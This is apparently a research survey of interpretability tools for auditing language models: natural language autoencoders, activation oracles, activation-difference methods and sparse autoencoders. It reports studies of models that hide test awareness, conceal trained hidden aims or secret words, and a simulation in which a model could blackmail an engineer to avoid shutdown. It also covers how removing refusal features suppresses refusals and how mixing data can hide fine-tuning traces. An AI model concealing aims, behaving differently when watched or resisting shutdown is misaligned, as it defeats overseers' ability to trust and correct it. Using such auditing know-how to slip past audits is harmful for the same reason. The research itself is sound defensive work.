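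The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training in Anthropic's models, although training might be expected to lower it if true claims help more. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, retrained NLAs for three open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters and found that false or unsupported claims became more common as the FVE rose. They also checked four of the NLAs that Anthropic had released and found that between 76% and 93% of the claims contradicted the text or had no support in it. For a text that gave the singer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, the description called him Kristopher Ellis, then gave the surname Gellell, then called him Tracy Ellzell.

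All these error rates come from comparing descriptions with the original text, which a reader who has only the activations can't do. Such a reader could still count how often a claim repeats across neighbouring positions, if they have those activations, or delete claims and rerun the reconstructor. But to know how far to trust either check, they would need to have tested it on similar texts that they could read. In the example about Jonn Hart, a reader could suspect an error because the three names contradict one another, but they would have no such clue if the description gave a single wrong name.

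To measure what a reader can learn without the text, Lek and colleagues also gave a language model only the description and asked it multiple-choice questions. The model correctly answered 79% to 86% of questions about properties such as the text's topic, language and tense, and picked the true continuation from ten candidates 97% to 99% of the time. A description can therefore be a good guide to the kind of text and what comes next, even though most of the individual claims made by these same released NLAs were unsupported.

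### Editing a description to steer the model

Comparing a description with the original text can't show whether it is right about the model's own processing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested some claims about that processing by editing the description and using the reconstructor to turn the edit into a vector.

Researchers gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the natural language autoencoder's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and "carrot" to "cheese" throughout the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house".

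This could mean only that the vector makes the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoided that problem. The user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers edited the NLA's description to say that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, and steered the model with the difference. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often than it did with a random vector, although the edit added no instruction to do so. However, small changes to the prompt altered the original behaviour, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

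### Signs of test awareness that the model doesn't write down

Developers simulate dangerous situations to test how a model behaves in them, and the results may be misleading if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Models sometimes write that they suspect they are being tested, but they may also represent the suspicion without writing it down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team now prioritises this kind of hidden reasoning, partly because newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their steps.

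Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took Opus 4.6's responses to 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. They picked 50 random tokens from each response and had the NLA describe the activation at each one. They counted a response as test-aware if a language-model grader found a reference to a test or benchmark in at least one of its 50 descriptions. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

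By this measure, more than 5% of responses were test-aware on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, no response mentioned a test in its written output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary of the work, gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive behaviour while coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. The rate was below 1% for ordinary conversations with users and 4% (2 of 50) for coding sessions inside Anthropic. Both of those flagged sessions were about designing evaluations.

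The comparison with ordinary conversations is important because any of the 50 descriptions for a response could be a false alarm. If one description in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, about 5% of responses would be flagged, since 1 − 0.999^50 ≈ 0.049. The measure can also miss awareness. In a simulation where the model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, the number of responses flagged was lower than the number that openly mentioned a test. Few of the sampled tokens were near those mentions, and even the descriptions of tokens that were nearby didn't reflect them.

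Nobody can observe directly whether a model represents a situation as a test, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed as expected. They computed a steering vector from the difference between a prompt stating that the model was being tested and a similar prompt that didn't. Adding the vector raised the rate on all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate. They also rewrote the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more like real requests. The rate fell or stayed the same on all 11, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

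These checks support using the measure to compare evaluations, but they don't make it a probability, so a rate of 26% doesn't mean that the model was 26% confident.

### An audit without the training data

The target for the second use was a model organism, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to have a hidden aim, so the answer was known in advance. Its training data included invented documents about an Oxford study of reward models, which score answers during training. The fictional study listed 52 biases that all reward models supposedly shared, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Further training taught the target to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal this.

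The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 that could question the target and inspect it with tools. To win, the auditor had to show in its report that the target knew of these biases as a documented phenomenon, not just that it put chocolate in recipes. The researchers trained the NLA on generic text that contained none of the invented documents, and in the main test the auditor could not search the target's training data.

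According to Anthropic, the auditor won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. One of these tools, a sparse autoencoder trained on the same generic text, revealed individual biases but not the idea that connected them. In a typical win, the auditor asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, ran the NLA across the response and found descriptions that referred to known biases of reward models.

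This is a large relative improvement, but the auditor still failed in at least 85% of runs. The result also depended on the layer. Explanations from an NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the network mentioned reward models, while those from an NLA trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases but not their common source. When the auditor could search the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, searching alone worked well and the NLA didn't help.

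The verbalizer also had the advantage of starting as a copy of the model organism, so its weights had already been trained on the invented documents. Some of its descriptions may have drawn on that knowledge, as happened when Li and colleagues' verbalizer answered questions about made-up people whom only the verbalizer had learned about. This hardly matters to an auditor, because the verbalizer's knowledge came from the target, but it matters to anyone who wants to conclude that the information was in the activation.

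### Identifying an activation without explaining it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a good reconstruction shows only that a description picks out the right activation. They imagine a description with two parts. One links the activation to apologetic words such as "sorry", and the other interprets it as the model's decision to break bad news gently. The first part may be enough for the reconstruction. Deleting the second part, or replacing it with the claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would affect the score only as far as the change in wording moved the reconstructed vector, regardless of whether the claim was true.

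They see the same pattern in the deletion experiment, where false claims related to the text helped the reconstruction more than unrelated ones. This is what one would expect if the score rewards closeness and truth matters only because true claims tend to be close. The experiment also covered only claims about the text, so it provides no evidence on claims about what the model was doing.

Dingeto roughly estimated how little the score depends on details by taking 1,517 specific claims from the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B and replacing each one separately with a false alternative. Only about 2% of the changes noticeably worsened the reconstruction. The true share is probably higher because the method is insensitive. A similar check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Probes trained on the same activations were about three times less accurate on specific facts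 than on the general subject. Many of the details may therefore never have been in the activation, in which case no verbalizer could have reported them reliably.

On test awareness, Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and ordinary use. But that state could represent the artificial style of the prompt or the format of a benchmark, and would respond to the researchers' manipulations in much the same way. Similarly, they read the experiment with odd and even numbers as showing that the activation affects the choice of number, but not that the activation is a belief about rewards.

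Their argument about the score is sound, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues do not claim that reconstruction proves a description true. They recommend treating descriptions as hypotheses and testing them by other means, as they did with the faulty training data. Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice is hardest to follow where people most want to use NLAs, because a model suspected of deception has no planted aim to compare the description with. They propose that NLA reports list claims that identify an activation separately from claims about its role, and that auditors test the latter by steering before relying on them. The error rate for claims about the text would serve as a minimum estimate of the error rate for claims that nobody can check.

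### A reward for ruling out possibilities

In September 2026, Lek and colleagues showed that correct information about which activation is present can also leave the standard reward unchanged. The reconstructor must output a single vector. If that vector and the activation both have length 1, the lowest possible average loss is 2 − 2‖μ‖, where μ is the average of all the activations that fit the description.

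Suppose an activation is equally likely to point east, west, north or south. The average of the four directions is zero, so the best possible loss is 2. If a description correctly narrows the direction to east or west, the average of those two is also zero and the best possible loss is still 2. Ruling out half the possibilities therefore doesn't increase the verbalizer's reward.

An alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description and a copy of the activation with random noise added, and rewards descriptions that help remove the noise. For example, if the noisy vector points north-east, the true direction could be north or east. The description "east or west" rules out north, so it earns a reward. Training repeats this at many noise levels.

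The percentages of claims that contradicted the text or had no support in it were:

| Target model | Standard training | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3 | 72.8 |

The descriptions remained about as useful for answering questions about the text. They contained fewer contradictions and unfinished sentences, but most of their claims were still unsupported. The new reward prevents most of the deterioration during training, but it doesn't reward truth any more directly than the old one did.

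### More layers, and the effect of longer training

In November 2026, Bazzani and Mossing reported adding a stage of 50 training steps to NLAs for Qwen3-8B. In this stage, a language model read the original text and scored each description for accuracy, and the score was used as a reward. The descriptions became considerably more accurate. When the researchers applied this reward throughout training, the verbalizer's descriptions avoided errors by being vague. For example, it described a list of music genres as a "music listing involving release or artist context". The researchers also gave the verbalizer activations from 28 layers instead of one, along with a summary of earlier positions. Together, the changes improved results on most of their tests.

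Those tests came closer to real audits than checking claims against a text. One used blog posts, old books and English essays to see whether descriptions reveal the writer's age group, historical period or native language. Under almost all of 32 ways of asking, Qwen3-8B guessed these better from the NLA's descriptions than from the text. The NLA could not easily have produced that result by copying the text. The text did contain the information, since the stronger Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B when both read it. The NLA apparently revealed information that Qwen3-8B represented but didn't use when asked.

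In another test, Qwen3-8B was given 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct option marked, then one with a wrong option marked. When it chose the wrong option, the NLA's description had to show whether the mark caused the mistake or the model would have made it anyway.

Every score improved during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Over the next 400, descriptions became better at revealing secret words and concepts that the researchers had injected into the activations. They became worse at revealing a text's historical period and the method behind an answer to a maths problem, even though the reconstructions kept improving. Scores for the writer's age and for the cause of mistakes barely changed. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that information useful to an auditor can be replaced by information that helps the reconstructor more. A rising FVE is therefore a poor guide to when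 to stop training.

They also tried to reduce the cost by averaging the activations over a stretch of text and describing the average. This helped detect passages in which the model had made up data, as long as the stretch was no longer than the passage. Averaging made secret words harder to find, because those showed up mainly at the start of the reply. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a trained NLA also works on lightly fine-tuned copies of its target, which can save money too.

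### Training the model being read

In July 2026, Dingeto proposed changing the target model instead of the NLA. The method, RECAP, adds small linear predictors to the target during training. Each must predict a chosen fact from the hidden state, such as whether a certain word occurred recently, and training adjusts the target's weights to make this possible. Afterwards, an auditor can train a fresh probe for the same facts and use it to check the verbalizer's output.

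In the artificial setting, new NLAs trained on such a target described the chosen facts almost perfectly, and the private codes disappeared. The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a small language model trained on ordinary text. With RECAP, 44% of the words that the verbalizer listed as present were present, compared with 6% without it. The probe was much more reliable than the verbalizer. Given one true and one false claim, it ranked the true one higher about 96% of the time, compared with 82% for a probe on the ordinary model. Keeping 64 words readable did not clearly reduce the model's ability to predict text, but keeping 512 did.

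Once trained, such a probe needs only the activation, so it can check a description when the original text is missing. But it covers only facts the developer chose in advance, and adding RECAP to a model requires training the model further. The facts may also not affect the model's behaviour, since the output barely changed when Dingeto replaced the activations that contained them.

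## Finding what a model was fine-tuned on from activations on unrelated text

A fine-tuned model is one that has been trained further on a smaller collection of texts. An auditor can run any text through such a model but may not have the texts used to fine-tune it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that activations on random web pages often reveal what those texts were about. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens (ADL), needs the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning but none of the training data.

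### How the Activation Difference Lens works

1. Run 10,000 random web texts through the original model and the fine-tuned one. Record the hidden states halfway up each model at the first five tokens of every text.
2. At each of these tokens, subtract the original model's state from the fine-tuned model's state.
3. Average the differences over all the texts, separately for each of the five positions.
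4. Turn each average into words with Patchscopes, which pastes a vector into a prompt and lets the model continue.
5. Steer the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of the average to its hidden states while it answers ordinary requests. A second language model looks for the largest multiple that still leaves the answers coherent.

The average for position j is

δ̄_j = (1/N) Σ_i [ h_j^ft(x_i) − h_j^base(x_i) ],

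where x_i is the i-th web text, N is 10,000, and h_j^ft and h_j^base are the hidden states at position j in the fine-tuned and original models.

In the earlier example, the first number measures food and the second politeness. Suppose three web texts have the states (3, 1), (1, 2) and (0, −1) in the original model. After the model is trained on cake recipes, their states are (4.1, 1.2), (1.9, 1.7) and (1, −0.9). The differences are (1.1, 0.2), (0.9, −0.3) and (1, 0.1), and their average is (1, 0). Averaging cancels the changes that vary from text to text and leaves the increase in the food number that all three texts share.

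The first few tokens are useful because the model has processed almost none of the web page by then, so the difference can hardly reflect the page's content. Later positions, up to the 128th token, still revealed some information about the fine-tuning, but generally less.

### Cats, risky investments and cakes

Minder and colleagues steered three of their models while asking for a clean two-sentence joke about a barista and a quantum physicist:

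| Training data | Words from the average difference | Start of the steered answer |
|---|---|---|
| Lists of numbers that instil a love of cats | cat, tiger, kitty | "Sure, here is a cozy cat coffee" |
| Risky financial advice | stocks, options, investments | "Triple the risk to make returns?" |
| Invented facts about baking cakes | culinary, masterful, Korean words for art and science | "Science in a Glass: Cake Baking Method" |

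For the second and third models, the steered answers resembled the training texts. The first model had trained only on numbers, with no mention of cats, so the method recovered the training's effect on the model rather than the content of the training data.

### Results on 33 models

The full test covered 33 model organisms built from seven models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned invented facts from synthetic documents, and six were trained on harmful advice about medicine, money or extreme sports. Another six were "taboo" models, which hint at a secret word without saying it. The last was the cat-loving model.

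At the most revealing position, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words from Patchscopes were related to the training subject. Picking out that position took a grader who already knew the subject, which an auditor would not. So the researchers also gave the words and steered answers for all five positions to an agent built on GPT-5 and asked it to work out what each model had been fine-tuned on. This agent could also send a few prompts to the original and fine-tuned models, while the agents it was compared with could only chat with the two models.

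Another language model graded the agents' reports from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant that the agent had found the broad subject, while higher grades required details, such as a particular false claim about oven temperatures. The percentages of models on which the agents reached each grade were:

| Agent | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| ADL, no prompts | 82 | 24 |
| ADL, up to 5 prompts | 91 | 30 |
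| Chat only, up to 50 prompts | 39 | 1 |

Minder and colleagues describe this as more than twice as good as the chat-only agent at identifying the broad aim and over 30 times better at identifying details. The second ratio is imprecise because the chat-only agent almost never got the details right. That agent did very well on the taboo models, whose replies openly reveal that they are playing a guessing game.

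An auditor may not have the version of the model from immediately before fine-tuning. For ten of the models trained on invented facts, the researchers instead used an older version from before chat training. The difference between the two versions then also included the effects of chat training, but the agent did about equally well. The narrow training contributed much more to the difference than the chat training did.

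### Overfitting to a single subject

Minder and colleagues attribute the trace to overfitting. If every training text is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions on those texts by always representing cakes, whatever the input. This should make its predictions on other text slightly worse.

To test this, they ran both models on the same text and replaced one component of the fine-tuned model's state, the part along δ̄, with the original model's:

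h̃ = P h^base + (I − P) h^ft, where P = δ̄ δ̄ᵀ / ‖δ̄‖².

In the example, δ̄ is (1, 0), so the first text's state changes from (4.1, 1.2) to (3, 1.2), which removes the extra food but keeps the small change in politeness. In all three base models tested, this replacement made predictions worse on the training texts. On web text, it improved predictions in two of the models. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, it made predictions slightly worse, but replacing other directions had a similar effect.

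If overfitting is the cause, more varied training data should weaken the trace. The researchers added ordinary web text to 40,000 documents containing invented facts. Just 4,000 web texts weakened the trace considerably, and with 40,000 the agent's average grade no longer rose above 2. However, the models also learned the invented facts less well. This was most noticeable in Llama 3.2 1B, where adding only 4,000 web texts reduced the trace to the level of an ordinary model. Some of the drop may therefore reflect weaker learning rather than learning that is harder to detect.

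ADL found little or no trace of chat training, which uses examples on many subjects, and only a partial trace when image-and-text models were adapted to a particular field. It therefore works well for detecting that a model was trained on one narrow subject, but not for finding out what a model learned from a large and varied training run. Finding no trace is weak evidence that a model is unchanged, especially since anyone who wants to hide the subject can mix ordinary text into the training data.

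The result also affects how researchers should interpret tests on model organisms. A method that identifies what a narrowly trained model was fine-tuned on may be detecting only this constant shift, which would be much weaker in a commercial model. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing as much unrelated text into the fine-tuning data as possible without losing the organism's intended behaviour.

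### Models that keep a secret

In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three kinds of secret-keeping model. A taboo model learns its secret word, such as "gold", "moon" or "flag", from 300 conversations that hint at the word but never contain it. The second kind answers as though it knew the user's gender but denies knowing it. The third follows Base64-encoded instructions without revealing what they are.

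In an earlier version of the study, Cywiński and colleagues trained the taboo and gender models without unrelated chats, and methods that read activations were unrealistically effective on the taboo models. They then added ten times as many unrelated conversations as secret-related ones. After that, almost nothing recovered the taboo word on prompts that directly demanded the secret. They point out that a model can refuse such a request without first retrieving the word, in which case the activations may not contain it.

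The other two secrets were easier to get. The best method was to write the start of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and let the model continue. This worked more than 90% of the time and didn't use activations.

Activation oracles did better than other methods that read a model's internals. The 21% success rate mentioned earlier came from 20 taboo models based on Gemma 2 9B, though Karvonen and colleagues had trained the oracle only on the original Gemma. About 90% of the taboo models' training data was ordinary chat, so the constant shift is less likely to explain the result. On the hidden Base64 instructions, an oracle reached 59%, and the best other internals-based method reached 52%. Both methods did much worse than starting the model's reply for it.

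### Identical text, different answers

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) can also reveal a taboo word, which a model has been fine-tuned to conceal. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* tested them on 12 such models, made by fine-tuning three copies of each of four original models, one to conceal "moon", one "ship" and one "snow". The NLAs had been trained only on the original models. Their descriptions contained the taboo word at 14% to 27% of token positions, although it appeared in only 3 of the 384 transcripts.

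The strongest evidence comes from the user's message and the markers separating it from the reply, which were the same in all three models' transcripts. The model's own secret word appeared in the descriptions at 12% to 25% of those positions, and another model's secret word at no more than 2.8%. In one case, a user asked for the secret word in a single-word answer. At the same token of that request, the descriptions from the NLA for Gemma 3 12B included a "celestial body" for the moon model, word associations for "ship" for the ship model, and ice and weather for the snow model.

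The three answers differed only because fine-tuning had changed the activations. Text inversion, in which a verbalizer merely reconstructs the nearby text, would have produced the same description for every model, since the text was the same. Chance can't explain the differences either, because the researchers had the verbalizer output its most probable word at every step. Nor could the verbalizer have learned the secrets in advance, as it might have in the hidden-aim audit, because one verbalizer with one set of weights gave all three answers.

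Using a verbalizer trained on the original model may also have helped. Bersia and Gaintseva found that an oracle trained on a secret-keeping model's own activations could learn to overlook the secret.

A constant shift towards "moon" would produce the same description, so the comparison does not show that the moon model was computing anything about the moon at that token. It also does not rule out text inversion at the many positions where the description did not name the word. In Llama 3.3 70B, the word was readable at 21% of positions in the user's message and 15% in the model's reply. It was therefore present before the model began writing a hint, as we would expect from a constant shift.

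### Describing the difference itself

A verbalizer can also take the difference between two models' activations as input. This removes much of what both models represent about the text and leaves mostly what fine-tuning changed. Karvonen and colleagues tried this on six models trained on half harmful advice and half ordinary chat. They gave the differences to an activation oracle and prompted it to describe what was happening in the text. An auditing agent that used the oracle's answers averaged about 2 out of 5 on the ADL grading scale, the same as one that used ADL. A score of 2 is enough to identify a subject such as risky finance. Unlike the oracle, which needed no adjustment, ADL needed about 100 trial answers to find a good steering strength.

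In October 2026, *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* applied NLAs to the same problem. NLAs learn to describe whole activations, so they might not be able to describe the difference between two. The researchers first tested this with word analogies, such as adding the activations for "king" and "woman" and subtracting the one for "man", which should give something close to "queen". They tried 30,176 such combinations on four models. When the activations were taken at the words themselves, the descriptions named the expected word 80% to 87% of the time and almost never mentioned the subtracted one.

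They then compared the methods on three copies of Qwen2.5-7B trained on harmful advice. The average grades out of 5 were:

| Training data | ADL | Activation oracle | NLA | Chat only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice | 4.20 | 4.73 | 2.93 | 1.93 |
| Bad medical advice | 2.93 | 2.00 | 2.80 | 1.87 |
| Extreme sports | 3.53 | 2.80 | 2.27 | 1.60 |
| Average | 3.55 | 3.18 | 2.67 | 1.80 |

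Only three models were tested, so the order of the first three methods is uncertain, but all three beat chatting. The NLA's writing style may have lowered its grades. Its descriptions usually open with the kind of document, such as a blog article, and mention the subject only in passing, and the agent tended to treat the repeated opening as the main finding. ADL and the oracle received higher grades here than in Karvonen and colleagues' test, but a high grade in that test required signs of broader misbehaviour, and most of its models gave harmful answers only on the subject they were fine-tuned on.

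The researchers also examined 80 taboo models, with 20 secret words for each of four original models. The NLA named the right word for most of them from activations on everyday requests unrelated to the secrets. The most revealing tokens came before the user's message, in the formatting markers and the standing instruction "You are a helpful assistant." A model's activations at these tokens are the same in every conversation that starts this way, so an auditor can look for the word without designing a special prompt or having the fine-tuned model write anything.

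Some apparent successes were false positives. For Qwen2.5-7B, at least one of the NLA's four descriptions contained "book" in 40% of the cases where the secret was a different word. "Song" also appeared often for the wrong models. Finding "book" in a description of the "book" model is therefore weak evidence that the NLA detected the secret. Other wrong words rarely appeared. An auditor who doesn't know the secret can reduce this problem by describing several other fine-tuned models in the same way and discounting any word that appears for all of them.

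Further training on differences made the NLA more accurate. The researchers rewarded it for naming the secret words of six taboo models and for completing word analogies, then tested it on seven models with new secret words. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of descriptions that named the right word rose from 9.2% to 35.8%. Most wrong words appeared in less than 2% of descriptions, but the NLA began to mention "snow" in up to 12.6% of descriptions for several models with other secret words. For Gemma 3 12B, the share that named the right word rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%. The Qwen version also became less likely to mention that the model was hiding something, so the training may have taught it to look for a single word at the expense of other information. The researchers have not tested whether this training helps uncover other kinds of fine-tuning.

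Whether an NLA can be reused this way also depends on how much the model has changed. The NLA for Qwen2.5-7B worked on lightly fine-tuned copies but failed on Qwen2.5-Coder, a version trained on more than 5.5 trillion further tokens, mostly code.

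## How the training text of a sparse autoencoder shapes what it finds

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a learned dictionary. Researchers then try to work out what each feature represents. Training an SAE requires no labels, but somebody has to choose the text that produces the activations. In 2024, researchers trained two dictionaries for the same small chatbot, one on web text and one on chats. Only the dictionary trained on chats could use a few features to capture the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests.

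### Two equations and a loss

A single number in an activation often responds to several unrelated things. One possible reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than its activations have numbers by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. This works only if few features are active at once, because otherwise they interfere with one another. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, tried to recover the directions with a small network that processes an activation x in two steps:

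c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc = Σ_i c_i f_i

Each row of M is one feature, f_i, with length 1. The first step gives each feature a coefficient based on how far x points in its direction, plus a learned offset b. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The second step adds up the features in those amounts. Training minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁,

where ‖c‖₁ is the sum of the coefficients and α sets the price of using them. The features need a fixed length because longer ones would allow smaller coefficients, which would reduce the penalty without making the sum any sparser.

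In the earlier example, a rude restaurant review had the activation (4, −2), where the first number measured food and the second politeness. With b = 0 and α = 0.1, a dictionary with features for food (1, 0), politeness (0, 1) and rudeness (0, −1) gives Mx = (4, −2, 2) and c = (4, 0, 2). The sum 4·(1, 0) + 2·(0, −1) equals the original activation, so the loss is only the penalty, 0.1 × 6 = 0.6. Without the rudeness feature, the reconstruction would be (4, 0) and the loss 4 + 0.4 = 4.4. This dictionary has three features for activations of two numbers, while real ones have thousands or millions of features. Many newer SAEs, called TopK, replace the penalty with a rule that keeps only the k largest coefficients.

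The features come without names, so Cunningham and colleagues showed a language model passages that activated a feature and had it describe the feature. They scored each description by the correlation between the feature's predicted and actual activity in other passages. A feature described as the letter W and words beginning with it scored 0.55, one described as legal terms and court cases scored 0.19, and one described as actions scored −0.11. On average, SAE features scored higher than directions from simpler methods, but the advantage had almost disappeared by the final layer.

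### Features that always occur together

Suppose an SAE trains on a collection in which every text about food is also polite, and to the same degree. The activations then all lie on one line, at points such as (1, 1) and (2, 2). A dictionary with separate features for food and politeness reconstructs them perfectly, and so does a dictionary with a single feature halfway between the two, (1, 1)/√2. We therefore can't tell from the reconstruction error whether the network represents one property or two. The sparsity penalty is lower for the merged feature, because it reconstructs (2, 2) with one coefficient of 2.83 instead of two coefficients of 2.

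A text about food that is neither polite nor rude would distinguish the two dictionaries. With α = 0.1, the losses are:

| Activation | Separate features | One merged feature |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2), food and politeness | 0 + 0.40 = 0.40 | 0 + 0.28 = 0.28 |
| (2, 0), food alone | 0 + 0.20 = 0.20 | 2 + 0.14 = 2.14 |

The merged dictionary's loss is 1.94 higher on each text about food alone but 0.12 lower on each of the others, so its average loss is lower unless at least 6% of the texts are about food alone. A collection can contain examples that separate two features but too few to affect the result. Lowering α would lower the 6% threshold.

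### Refusal in Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat

The 2024 study used the "refusal direction", which researchers already understood. It is a chatbot's average activation on harmful instructions minus its average on harmless ones, both taken at the last token. Removing this direction from the model's activations makes the model much less likely to refuse, so a good dictionary for a chatbot should be able to represent it.

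Both SAEs had 32,768 features and trained on 400 million tokens, using activations from the middle of Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat. One used the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text, and the other used LmSys-Chat-1M, a collection of conversations with chatbots. The researchers put the web passages into the chatbot's own message format, so a difference in formatting can't explain the results. The percentages of variance explained were:

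| SAE trained on | Tested on chats | Tested on web text |
|---|---|---|
| Chats | 81.2 | 74.2 |
| Web text | 75.4 | 80.8 |

By this measure, each SAE was only a few points worse on the kind of text it wasn't trained on. The difference was much larger for the refusal direction. It took more than 32 features from the web dictionary to reconstruct the direction better than a single feature from the chat dictionary.

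The chat features were also easier to interpret. The two that contributed most to the direction were active on the formatting tokens at the end of a harmful request, just before the refusal. In the web dictionary, the largest contributor was often active at the end of the chatbot's replies, and the second largest was active on line breaks, often in texts about chemistry. The web dictionary also had a harm-related feature, but it activated on words such as "bomb" and "terrorists". The researchers suggest that harmful subjects are common on the web while harmful instructions are rare, so a separate feature for the instructions would add little to a dictionary of limited size.

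They then removed one feature at a time from the model's activations and gave it 100 harmful requests. Removing the best chat feature prevented more refusals than removing the best web feature, and slightly more than removing the refusal direction. They did not score how harmful or competent the answers were.

The text mattered more than the version of the model. The researchers also trained an SAE on chats, using activations from the original Qwen model before its chat training. This SAE represented the chatbot's refusal direction better than the one trained on web text with the chatbot's own activations. One possible reason, suggested by research published in 2026, is that chat training mostly recombines features the model already has. In that research, SAEs trained on original models reconstructed the activations of their chat versions about equally well.

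The Qwen study covered one small model, with one training run for each combination of model and text. In a related 2025 test, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind used probes to detect harmful intent in requests that contained jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's refusals. Ordinary linear probes were nearly perfect, even on new jailbreaks. Probes limited to one SAE feature did much worse, and those that used about 20 features worked well only on familiar jailbreaks. Fine-tuning the SAEs on chats closed about half of the gap, so unsuitable training text was probably only part of the problem.

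Major releases have since included chat-specific SAEs. In December 2025, Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope 2, with SAEs for every layer of its Gemma 3 models. According to *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* (Google DeepMind, 2025), the models have up to 27 billion parameters, and every SAE for an original model comes with a version fine-tuned for the chat model. The team also says in the announcement that it has given fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority.

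### Audits with and without the right documents

An auditor trying to find a hidden aim doesn't know in advance which feature to look for. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken et al., July 2025) describes an AI agent that investigates models using chat, data analysis and interpretability tools. One of its targets was the model organism that had learned about supposed biases of reward models from invented documents. The agent could succeed with an SAE trained on text that included those documents, but failed with one trained on text without them.

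In Anthropic's 2026 audit of a version of the same model organism, an SAE trained on generic text also did not reveal the idea connecting the individual biases, though a natural language autoencoder sometimes did.

The SAE may have succeeded earlier because it worked as a complicated way of searching the documents. If so, it adds little, because an auditor who has the documents can search them directly. Alternatively, the idea may have been too rare in generic text to get its own feature, even though the model's activations represented it. The natural language autoencoder's success fits this second explanation better, unless its verbalizer relied on what it had itself learned from the documents.

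*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested a ready-made SAE on 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Each version had been trained to show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret geopolitical loyalty, and not to admit it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 that could only chat with the models identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. Giving it the SAE features most active on 50 generic prompts helped little on any type of model, including the easiest to audit, which were trained on documents describing their own behaviour.

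This is weaker evidence about training text than the comparison by Bricken and colleagues, because Sheshadri and colleagues did not test an SAE trained on the documents. Their agent also often failed to make use of tools that had revealed relevant evidence, so the SAE's output may have been more informative than the agent's results suggest.

### Different seeds, different features

Two runs on identical training text can produce quite different dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. The SAEs had separate encoder and decoder matrices, so each feature had one vector for detecting it and another for reconstructing the activation. They paired the features of two SAEs as closely as possible and counted a pair as shared if its two encoder vectors had a cosine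 similarity of at least 0.7 and its two decoder vectors did too.

SAEs with 131,000 features trained on one part of Llama 3 8B shared only 30% of their features, while SAEs with about 33,000 features on the much smaller Pythia 160M shared 42%. Even among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in any one had no match in the other eight. Larger dictionaries overlapped less, and longer training increased the overlap. SAEs with a sparsity penalty were more consistent than TopK SAEs.

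The most frequently active features tended to appear in all nine SAEs and the rarest in only one, although some unmatched features were active very often. Unmatched features could still be meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. Its counterpart in another SAE had a similarity of only 0.10 and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations, but that researchers should not treat it as a complete list of the features a model uses.

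Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much text an SAE needs. They trained four kinds of SAE on three language models, using 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, and compared the results with SAEs trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was only modestly worse with 5 million tokens and generally very close to the 500-million reference with 25 million. The features took much longer to settle. For Gemma 2 2B, the percentages that matched a feature in the reference SAE, by the same 0.7 standard, were:

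| Training tokens | SAE with a sparsity penalty | TopK variant |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 28 | 2 |
| 25 million | 41 | 17 |
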